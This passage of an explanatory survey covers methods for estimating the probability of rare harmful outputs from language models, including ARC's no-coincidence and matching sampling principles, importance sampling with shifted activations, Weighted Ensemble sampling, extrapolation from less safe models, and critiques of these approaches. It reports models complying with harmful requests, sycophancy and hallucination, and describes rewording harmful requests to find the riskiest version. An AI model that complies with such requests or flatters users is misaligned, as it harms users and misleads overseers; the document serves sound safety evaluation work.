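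ARC accepts the last point for ordinary facts. If 1,024 different programs each have a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will, and those cases need no explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to occur in any of the cases considered, as with the circuits at $n = 20$. This reply seems to deal with the commenter's examples, such as a simple program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. It doesn't deal with the worry about blind spots, because the conjecture needs one verifier that recognizes every possible kind of structure.

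David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, has a related doubt. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he calls the principle "dubious" but "somewhat plausibly true". He notes that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, for example to argue that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Nobody has created a formal language for such arguments, and doing so would be revolutionary.

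Nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture as of early December 2026, and either would be hard to obtain. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. A specific counterexample would tend to fail, because showing that a family of circuits has the property requires a proof, and a verifier could accept that proof as advice. A refutation would probably have to show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

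### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that could replace the circuits. Such networks must behave like random functions, meaning that their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent when the weights are drawn at random. For deep, very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, they found that the condition for this is that the activation function is nonlinear and has an average output of zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. The result uses an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width.

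ReLU fails this condition because its output is never negative. Its average output is about 0.40 and its average squared output is 0.5. This positive average gives even uncorrelated inputs a correlation of $0.40^2/0.5$, or about 0.32, after one layer. By their formula, the correlation rises to 0.49 after two layers and 0.87 after ten, so a deep random ReLU network produces similar outputs for nearly all inputs. Correlations instead shrink toward zero with depth for tanh, which is symmetric around zero, and for ReLU with 0.40 subtracted from its output.

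Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each 1 or −1, and $n$ outputs. The property is that no input vector makes all the outputs negative, but as written, this isn't rare. There are $2^n$ input vectors, and each makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number that do is one. If the network acts like a random function, it has the property about 37% of the time, so no verifier can accept all networks with the property while rejecting 99% of random ones. Applying the property to only half of the outputs would fix this by lowering its probability to about $\exp(-2^{n/2})$.

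Their theorem is also weaker than the known result for random reversible circuits. It shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small for networks of practical width, whereas in those circuits it is exponentially small. Closing that gap may require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns random networks, so proving it would at best be a step toward a result about trained ones.

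### The matching sampling principle

ARC's current work relies more on another conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which is directly about estimation. The intuition, Hilton explains, is that random sampling is a blind search, so an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem should do at least as well.

Write $M_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$. In a first attempt at the principle, each type of network has an estimator $G$, and each choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$, no longer than roughly the weights themselves. Given $\theta$, $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must satisfy three requirements:

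1. It takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

This version fails because the explanation can be the answer itself. If the network's average output is 0.4937, $\pi$ can be "0.4937", and the estimator can copy it without using any information about the network.

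To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center gives the network a second input $c$, called the context. The explanation may depend on the weights but not on $c$, and the estimator has to do well on average over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

If $c$ is 100 bits long, there are $2^{100}$ different averages to estimate. That is far too many to list in the explanation $\pi$, so $\pi$ has to contain something that helps with all of them. The requirement can't extend to every context, though, because a context could encode an arbitrarily complicated program, and $\pi$ would contain no advice about it.

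ARC gives an example of how an explanation should help. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The reason may be that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 patterns happen to give a 1. The explanation then needs only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can run all 1,024 patterns and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 of them, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator should match sampling.

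Matching sampling isn't enough for rare events, because an estimate of zero already meets the second requirement when the probability is below about $\varepsilon^2$. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. Someone who guesses that a random combination never opens the lock has a tiny squared error without having learned anything about it. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

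### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation is useful in practice only if it can be found, and there is good reason to think that some can't be found from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that you can learn nothing from reading its code that you couldn't learn from running it. Winer concedes that if someone did this to a network's weights, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. A short explanation could still exist, consisting of the original program and a record of how it was scrambled, and someone who had watched the scrambling could write it down.

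ARC bases its "train and explain" version of the principle on this idea. It treats training as an algorithm that turns random bits, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, into finished weights. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes the same random bits, runs for about as long, and produces $\pi$. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over contexts and training runs. If this is right, training and explaining a model would together take about twice as long as training it alone.

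The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the explanation. Suppose the training algorithm tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. The explaining algorithm has access to this process, so its explanation can include the fact that the network was selected for being extreme, but the final weights contain no short proof of it. The estimator has to rely on the explanation without verifying it, which is acceptable only if the explaining algorithm is trustworthy.

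In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC describes a bolder version of the plan. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, good enough to answer typical questions about it. The explanation would leave unstructured details to the estimator, which would work out more of them as its computing budget grew. A very specific question might need extra advice, roughly as long as the question. This could matter for rare events, because a question about a precisely defined catastrophe may be very specific.

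No one has shown that any of this works for a structured network. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### No definition of "mechanistic"

The matching sampling principle also isn't yet a mathematical statement, because nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". This is a serious gap because ordinary sampling meets the first two requirements by design, so the principle would be trivially true without the third requirement, that the method be mechanistic.

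ARC's working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined behavior resembles the behavior it has examined. Winer applies the rule to the network's parts as well as its outputs, so an estimator that finds two neurons correlated on 100 samples may not conclude that they are correlated in general. The estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't generalize from them without a reason. Banning randomness would therefore exclude some legitimate methods, and it would still allow a method that generalizes from a fixed list of inputs. Hilton says ARC's researchers can now classify most algorithms with confidence, but not in a way that others can check. Until they can state the rule precisely, the principle can guide research but can't be proved or refuted.

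## Can model internals help to estimate rare full-length responses?

Model internals can help to estimate the probability of rare full-length responses, but the gain varies widely between methods. Researchers have checked estimates for undesirable responses only down to probabilities of about 1 in 100,000. The prompt is usually fixed, and the randomness comes from sampling the response token by token. The methods below all date from 2026. Most use internals to build a second model that fails more often. Weighted Ensemble sampling instead uses internals to pick out partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

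### Why full responses are harder than single tokens

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal model $q$ and reweights them to recover their probabilities under the target model $p$. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the weight is a product with one factor per token:

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Small differences between the models build up in this product. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10% on each token. After 200 tokens, the weights are so uneven that the sample is worth only 14% as much as the same number of equally weighted responses. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is worth one part in 66 million.

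Uneven weights do no harm among responses that don't show the event, because those count as zero anyway. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the squared relative error after $N$ samples as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's responses in which the event occurs, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different event responses. If $r$ is 20% and the proposal raises the probability of every event response by the same factor, so that $\chi^2 = 0$, 400 samples give a relative error of 10%, however rare the event is under the target model. If $\chi^2$ is 20 and $r$ is unchanged, the same relative error requires 10,400 samples.

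The other difficulty is deciding whether the event has happened. It is easy to check whether the next token is "tree", but judging a whole response usually takes a classifier. The estimate is then the probability that the classifier flags a response, so with the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, even a perfect estimator would give a risk of $10^{-4}$ for a model that never misbehaves.

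Automatic tests of code can have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) used security tests to judge generated programs. For two of the paper's rarest targets, all 13 failures in the reference counts came from programs that used the safe function but didn't catch an error it raised. These programs failed the test without showing the vulnerability it was meant to detect.

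### A proposal model with shifted activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by shifting the target model's activations along a direction associated with the behavior, by an adjustable amount. A larger shift produces more responses that show the behavior, but it also moves the proposal further from the target model, which makes the importance weights more uneven. They use two techniques to keep the two models close.

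One is to mix the shifted model's probabilities with the target model's at each token, using a weighted average as the proposal. If the target model has a 10% share, no single factor in the product can exceed 10, though the product could still reach $10^T$ in principle. The earlier safeguard of drawing a tenth of the complete samples from the target distribution is stronger, because it limits the weight of the whole response.

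The other is switching, in which the shifted model writes only the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest, so every later factor is exactly 1. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.3, switching after 10 tokens would make the effective sample size 41% of the actual size instead of one part in 66 million. Switching works when the opening of a response largely determines how it continues.

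That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the share of mixing and the switching point. Angell and colleagues look for the settings $\phi$ that come closest, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the unattainable perfect proposal, which would draw only responses that show the event. They draw pilot responses $y_i$ from a mixture of randomly chosen settings, $q_{\text{rand}}$, and pick the $\phi$ that maximizes

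$$\sum_i \frac{p(y_i)}{q_{\text{rand}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 otherwise. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. Evaluating another candidate $\phi$ requires no new responses, only one pass through the model for each pilot response. But the sum is empty if no pilot response shows the event, so the method needs some hits before it can tune itself.

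### How well the estimates match direct counts

The main test used the same 313 harmful requests and five models (roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters) as the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used one proposal per model for all of them. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal responses with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most of the estimates were close to the direct counts, and they estimated the saving at 10 to 20 times. On every model, the tuned proposal had a lower squared error than the fixed shifts they tried.

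They then tested 20 prompts for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts), none of which ask for anything harmful. A response counted only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, which excluded garbled text. On both models tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

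Mixing reduces the number of samples needed, but each sample can take up to twice as much computing because mixing requires both models' next-token probabilities at every step. The pilot takes additional computing.

Direct counting also uses too few responses to check the rarest cases. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 responses give one hit on average. Angell and colleagues left requests with no hits out of the comparison, which distorts it further. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of getting a hit, and the direct count then puts it at $10^{-4}$ or more, so an accurate estimate would look at least ten times too low. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for a request to Phi-4. No feasible count could confirm that number, and it could be so low because the proposal missed the main ways the model fails.

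The evidence is stronger for using the estimates to rank prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, then picked the version they estimated to be riskiest. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 ordinary responses to the original and 100 to the picked version. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the picked versions.

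### Splitting promising partial responses

Weighted Ensemble sampling avoids the product of token ratios by drawing all its text from the target model. Physicists developed it in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind, and a team at Tulane University adapted it to language models in October 2026 in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Start $N$ empty responses, each with weight $1/N$.
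2. Extend each one by a few tokens, sampled from the target model.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups by some measure of progress toward the event.
4. Within each group, draw a new set of partial responses at random, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed. Divide the group's total weight equally among them. Every group gets about the same number of places, so small groups expand and large ones shrink.
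5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the event.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses are in a promising group, each with a 1% chance of ending in the event, and the other 990 have no chance. The true probability is about $10^{-4}$, so direct sampling of 1,000 responses would produce 0.1 hits on average. After one regrouping, the promising group has 500 members with a combined weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. About five of them end in the event, which gives an estimate of $5 \times 0.00002 = 10^{-4}$. This estimate is less precise than one from five independent hits, because the 500 members share only 10 different beginnings.

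The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, because regrouping never changes a group's total weight. The choice affects only the variance. Ideally, each group would hold partial responses with the same chance of leading to the event, but knowing those chances would already solve the problem.

### How much hidden representations add

The classifier's score on the text so far can be a poor measure of progress early on, because an opening may lead to a toxic ending without containing anything toxic yet. The Tulane team therefore grouped early text by similarity in the model's activations and switched to the classifier's score later on.

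They compared these measures on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using one prompt and scoring the responses with a toxicity classifier. They ran each measure 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. An efficiency of 2 means direct sampling would need twice as many samples to reach the same variance.

| Grouping | Efficiency relative to direct sampling | Runs that returned zero |
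|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 91% |
| Classifier score throughout | 0.38 | 6% |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.01 | 9% |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then score | 2.02 | 6% |
| Layer 4, average over all tokens, then score | 2.16 | 3% |

In this test, using activations improved the estimates from worse than direct sampling to up to about twice as good. Even the best result was modest, with a relative error of about 160% for a single run, compared with 237% for direct sampling. The more useful gain may be fewer estimates of zero, which direct sampling with this budget would return in about 84% of runs. The best result's large error and few zeros suggest that most runs gave estimates that were too low and a few gave estimates that were far too high.

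The efficiencies are uncertain because a few large estimates can dominate the variance across 40 runs. The reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ is also uncertain. It comes from only about 13 hits in a million samples and has an error of about 28%, so we cannot tell whether an average estimate within 1% of the reference is more accurate than one within 4%.

The team also ran the method on larger models with safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 1,024 samples per run and compared the average of five runs with a direct count from 10,000 samples:

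| Category of request | Direct count | Error, activations then score | Error, score only | Error, Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 14% | 32% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 16% | 46% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 61% | 129% |

Activations again helped more than the classifier score alone. But these events aren't very rare, and direct sampling would have done well with the same budget. By the usual formula for sampling error, the average of five direct runs would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28% on the three categories. The rarest category was the only one where estimates from separate runs varied less than direct estimates would (a standard deviation of 0.0007 instead of 0.0016), and five runs give only a rough measure of that variation.

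The last column probably understates what Angell and colleagues' method can do. In the first two categories, the proposal produced harmful responses 2.3% and 1.9% of the time, less often than ordinary sampling did. A proposal is meant to make the event more common, so the rerun may have been poorly tuned.

Weighted Ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage if the definition of harm changes after the test. On another story prompt, the Tulane team lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the event's probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$, and recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The estimates from the versions with activations were within about 2% of the new reference. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on responses that met the original, stricter definition.

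### Extrapolating between two models

Developers often have another version of the same model in which the failure is common, such as one with less safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use such a version to build a path of intermediate models. They sample each token from a weighted average of the two models' logits, without changing the weights inside either network.

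Pernice and Aranguri measure the failure rate at several points along the path where failures are common, then extend the trend to the original model. This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly along the path as long as the rate is below about 50%. For example, if the rate is 10% halfway along the path and 1% at 70% of the way, the line gives $10^{-3.5}$, or about 1 in 3,200, for the original model. They found this linear trend by experiment, with no theoretical guarantee, and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

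Their test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. They split these requests into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 responses. Each method predicted which group a request belonged to, and its score was the probability that it ranked a random request the model had complied with above a random one it had not. Extrapolation matched the score of direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses.

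The factor of 30 therefore applies to ranking requests, and is weak evidence about the accuracy of the probabilities. A method whose estimates were all a hundred times too high would rank the requests just as well. Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the less safe model as its proposal, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

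### Getting the slope from a single batch

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), needs only one batch of judged responses. It applies when fine-tuning has made a failure rarer and both the earlier and later versions of the model are available. Fine-tuning changes the probability of each token. ALE reverses that change and continues past the earlier version until the failure becomes common.

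Write $\alpha$ for the position on this path, with the fine-tuned model at $-1$ and the earlier one at 0. If the rate $P(\alpha)$ is to be extrapolated from one point, the slope of its logarithm has to come from somewhere. Since $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of the probabilities $p_\alpha(y)$ of all failing responses, dividing its derivative by $P(\alpha)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y)\;\Big|\;y\text{ fails}\right].$$

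The slope is the average rate at which individual failing responses become more likely. The models' token probabilities give this rate for each response, so a batch with enough failures provides both the failure rate and its slope.

In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at $\alpha = 4.5$, a rate of 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from that point, so with a slope of 1.6, its estimated rate would be $0.12 \times e^{-1.6 \times 5.5}$, or about 1 in 55,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.4, and any bend in the line would add further error.

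The line bends once the failure rate nears 100%, so the batch has to come from a point below the bend. ALE finds that point without a judge, by measuring how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the earlier version. This requires many extra responses, but they don't need to be judged, so ALE mostly reduces the amount of judging. On one set of tests, ALE used 50,200 responses, of which 14,300 were judged, while a version of the cross-entropy method used 56,100, all of them judged.

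Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on Qwen3-8B with 41 targets, each an insecure way to write a short piece of code. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the probabilities found by direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. In a separate test on 32 targets, each a single code expression, they compared ALE with fitting a line to four points, as Pernice and Aranguri do, using the same number of judged responses. The median error was a factor of 1.35 for ALE and 2.11 for the fitted line.

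### When extrapolation beats reweighting

The same batch can also give an ordinary importance sampling estimate, which is unbiased and doesn't need a straight line. But like any importance sampling estimate, it will usually be far too low if the fine-tuned model mostly fails in ways that the amplified model rarely does. Five of the 12 targets that involved whole functions show the pattern. "Coverage" is the share of failures in the direct count that also appeared among the amplified model's failures:

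| Direct count | Coverage | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| $8.0\times10^{-5}$ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| $3.9\times10^{-3}$ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| $9.0\times10^{-5}$ | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

With low coverage, reweighting gave estimates up to 77 times too low, and once 11 times too high, probably because a single rare failure carried nearly all the weight. Extrapolation did better on these targets, although its estimate for the rarest was eight times too low. Reweighting was more accurate with high coverage, but an auditor can't measure coverage without the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning that at least one is wrong.

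Extrapolation can fail when the batch is above the bend. This happened on one further task, where 698 of 1,024 amplified responses failed and the extrapolated estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after they had the direct counts for that task, so its success there isn't evidence that it will catch other such cases.

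### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, is importance sampling with a proposal whose weights differ slightly from the target model's. Training makes the event more common in the proposal's responses and penalizes large departures from the target model. The final estimate uses fresh responses with exact importance weights. The main assumption is that developers can find a smooth training signal that favors all the important ways the event can occur. If the signal favors only some of them, the proposal may rarely produce the others.

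Yang and colleagues wanted reference probabilities far below what direct counting allows, so most of their tests use a simple event, that a given token $v$ appears somewhere in a response of $L$ tokens. Its probability is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}p(v\mid y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v\text{ is not in }y_{<t}]\right].$$

Every ordinary response contributes a positive number to this average, even if $v$ never appears. For the rarest events in 50-token responses, the formula gave reference values with an error below 1%. It is a very good estimator for such events, so Iterative Unalignment would be unnecessary for them in practice. Yang and colleagues excluded the formula from the methods they tested because most real failures have no such formula. Iterative Unalignment trained its proposal on the token's average log-probability, but its final estimates counted only whether the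 token had appeared.

The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), with probabilities down to about $10^{-9}$. Yang and colleagues measured how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For tokens with a probability between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token responses, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples after training, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training, Iterative Unalignment used about 950 times less computing time than direct sampling.

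Computing time fell much less for events that require three particular tokens. For the rarest of these, with a probability of about one in a million, it fell 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a set order. At about four in a million, it fell 11-fold when the tokens could appear in any order, probably because the proposal then has to cover more kinds of response. For events more common than about 1 in 10,000, direct sampling took less computing time, since training the proposal alone requires 38,400 responses for the single-token events.

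Yang and colleagues also compared different kinds of access to the model by applying the same training objective to a shift in the activations and to a shift in the logits. Changing the weights gave larger savings than either, and kept more of them as the accuracy requirement tightened. When they tuned the activation and logit shifts with the cross-entropy method instead of gradients, neither gave a measurable saving on 50-token responses. These cross-entropy runs didn't test Angell and colleagues' full method, which starts from examples of the behavior.

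### The methods compared

| Method | Internal access | Unbiased | Smallest probability checked | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted activations (Angell and colleagues) | Activations and token probabilities | Yes | About 1 in 10,000, from a single hit | 1 to 14 billion |
| Weighted Ensemble (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*) | Activations, which are optional | Yes | 1 in 81,000 on the small model, 1 in 400 in the Llama results above | 33 million and 8 billion |
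| Logit path (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of two models | No | 1 in 100,000, for ranking only | 4 billion |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of two versions | No for extrapolation, yes for reweighting | A few in 100,000 | 8 billion |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | Yes | About 1 in a billion | 120 million and 2.6 billion |

The two extrapolation methods use only the models' output probabilities, so they provide little evidence about whether using activations or weights helps. The best evidence comes from Weighted Ensemble sampling, where activations worked better than the classifier score, and from Iterative Unalignment, where changing the weights worked better than shifting the activations or logits.

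The one-in-a-billion figure isn't comparable with the others because it depends on events whose probability has an exact formula. Checking an estimate of $10^{-9}$ for harmful responses to within 10% would require generating and judging about 100 billion responses to a single prompt, with a classifier that makes far fewer than one false positive per billion responses.

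## What separates the tested cases from real prompts and real catastrophes?

Real prompts and real catastrophes differ from the benchmark in four ways, and each difference causes problems for different methods. The words of a real prompt depend on each other. Serious harm usually takes many tokens or actions, and a fallible judge has to recognize it. How often it happens also depends partly on facts about the world that the model may not encode.

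### Prompts whose words depend on each other

In ordinary text, "York" is far more likely after "New" than after "green". ITGIS, which treats positions as independent, can't represent this.

MHIS could handle such text with Wu and Hilton's suggestion of a second language model as the input distribution, but replacing the token in position $i$ would then change every later factor of the input's probability:

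$$\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}=\prod_{j\ge i}\frac{p(x'_j\mid x'_{<j})}{p(x_j\mid x_{<j})}.$$

Putting "green" in front of "York" could make the whole text thousands of times less likely, so the walk would reject most single-token changes. Transition path sampling, a technique from physics, offers a more suitable move, which is to cut the text at a random point, keep the beginning and have the language model write a new ending. For texts of a fixed length, the probabilities of the old and new endings then cancel out of the acceptance ratio, leaving only the change in the target's logit. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses this move on responses, and it would work equally well on prompts from a generative model.

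MHIS may still fail on larger models. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick gradient test to MHIS that discards poor moves before the model runs. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model. But on GPT-2, both versions gave estimates far from the ground truth. They suspect that the estimates were too low because, within 65,536 runs, the walk rarely reached inputs that produce the target.

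QLD and GA-AMLS need only samples, so they could use stored user prompts directly, but their independence assumptions may fit real text worse. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains Python code, and the model outputs the target only when two parts of the activation are both large enough. In prompts with code, each part is large enough a tenth of the time, independently of the other. In other prompts, neither ever is. The target's true probability is $0.001 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 100,000. Across all prompts, each part is large enough in 1 out of 10,000, so QLD would multiply these two probabilities and estimate 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times too low. Running QLD separately on prompts with code would fix this example, but real prompts differ in many other ways.

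Mechanistic estimates need a mathematical description of the inputs. If a language model supplies that description, the calculation has to include that model's weights too.

### Templates as a halfway house

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inputs simple and the text natural by filling in the names and numbers in nine school math problems at random. Because each slot is filled independently, the probability of every prompt is easy to calculate. The problems also have exact answers, so the test needs no judge.

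Their method resembles ITGIS without the gradients. It starts by choosing all values equally often, shifts each slot toward the values that appeared in failures, and reweights the results. This works because failures cluster around particular values. On a problem about colored golf balls, for example, the fraction of blue balls was 2/7 in about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures.

In the best case, where a failure meant that the model's majority answer over 16 attempts was wrong, the method needed 156 times fewer prompts than naive sampling for an equally precise estimate. With four attempts, it saved almost no prompts on the same model and problem. Savings elsewhere were at most about 17-fold. The failures were also fairly common by the benchmark's standards, with rates between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,900 for the three models on one template. Each template has only about 100,000 versions, so Kim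 and colleagues could run them all to get reference values.

Like Angell and colleagues' tuning step, this method needs some failures before it can learn anything. Gradients could help because they can indicate a promising direction before the first failure appears.

### Whole responses and actions

QLD's fast counting depends on the flat-sided region of final activations that produce a given token. A full response has no such region, because the prompt's last activation determines only the first token. The second token depends on another run of the model, which also uses activations from earlier layers and positions.

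One could estimate the probability of a particular response by estimating each token's probability given the earlier tokens and multiplying the results. But if the first token is rare, the later estimates require prompts that produced it, and the sample may contain none. A harmful message can also be worded in many ways. Even with only two interchangeable choices for each word, a 20-word message has about a million versions.

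Gradient search has a related problem. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the judge's verdict on a generated response gives no useful gradient for the prompt. MHIS could instead score prompts by the log-probability of one fixed harmful response, but it would then favor prompts that make that exact wording likely.

The input distribution is also harder to specify for agents, which can use tools as well as write text. When an agent reads a web page or runs a program, the result becomes part of its input, so the distribution has to describe how the outside world responds to each action.

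### When false alarms outnumber failures

When a judge model defines the event, its mistakes become part of the estimate. Let $p$ be the true probability of harm, $s$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The probability of a flag is

$$ps+(1-p)f.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10 million, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 1 in 10,000, a perfect estimator of the flag probability would give about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the true risk. More than 99.9% of flags would be mistakes. If developers then eliminated the harm, the estimate would fall by only 0.09%.

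Subtracting the false alarms would require an extremely accurate value of $f$, because an error of 0.01% in $f$ would shift the answer by about 11%. Measuring $f$ that precisely takes about 100 million false alarms, and therefore a trillion responses known to be harmless.

Having people review the flagged responses is more practical. Out of 10,000 flagged responses, they would find about nine real failures, enough for a rough estimate. Collecting 10,000 flags with naive sampling would take 100 million runs. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs and still provide responses to review, though a search guided by the judge may mostly find text that the judge wrongly flags. QLD and mechanistic estimates provide no responses to review, so they would need a judge that is almost never wrong.

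Wu and Hilton note that estimates over a very wide range of inputs would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident. Such a definition would reduce false alarms but may also exclude some real harms.

### Ten random words

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who questioned its no-coincidence principle, proposes a test that a useful method should pass. The prompt is ten words drawn independently and uniformly from an English dictionary, and the method must estimate the probability that ChatGPT's reply is at least 100 words long and ends in "I want to kill you".

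This question avoids two of the problems above, since the words are independent and a simple program can check the ending. The difficulty of long responses remains. Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because a story can reach that ending in too many unlikely ways.

Adapting the token-probability formula from Yang and colleagues' tests would help a little, since it gives a positive estimate even if the threat never appears in a sampled response. But Matolcsi's point about unlikely routes would still apply. Suppose a typical response contributes $10^{-13}$, while one response in 100 million builds up to a murderer's confession and contributes 0.01. The true probability is then about $10^{-10}$, and an average over 65,536 responses would almost always be a thousand times too low.

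If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, its answer depends on what it finds, and the model's weights don't contain that information.

### Three rare properties that may go together

Matolcsi's other test concerns this kind of missing information. Suppose analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or $8 \times 10^{-12}$.

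People who write extremely unkind prompts may well be more likely to write untrue ones. If a tenth of the untrue prompts have the other two properties, the probability of a prompt having all three is 1 in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher than the first estimate. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still have an 82% chance of containing no such prompt. The correlation could also be negative, and the true probability could then be lower than that estimate.

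A company with 100 million stored prompts could count these combinations directly if a program could recognize the properties using little compute. But Matolcsi notes that the properties an automated analysis finds won't have convenient human names like "unkindness". Recognizing them might require running the model itself on every prompt.

According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned. The estimator needs to account for a correlation between unkindness and untruth only if the model's weights encode it, and in that case a good explanation of the model should reveal it.

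Matolcsi finds this position reasonable but thinks it gives up most of the everyday value of such estimates. He expects that models usually contain no information about how often users will trigger an odd misbehavior. His objection seems right for predicting ordinary failures, since analyzing the weights can't recover information they don't contain.

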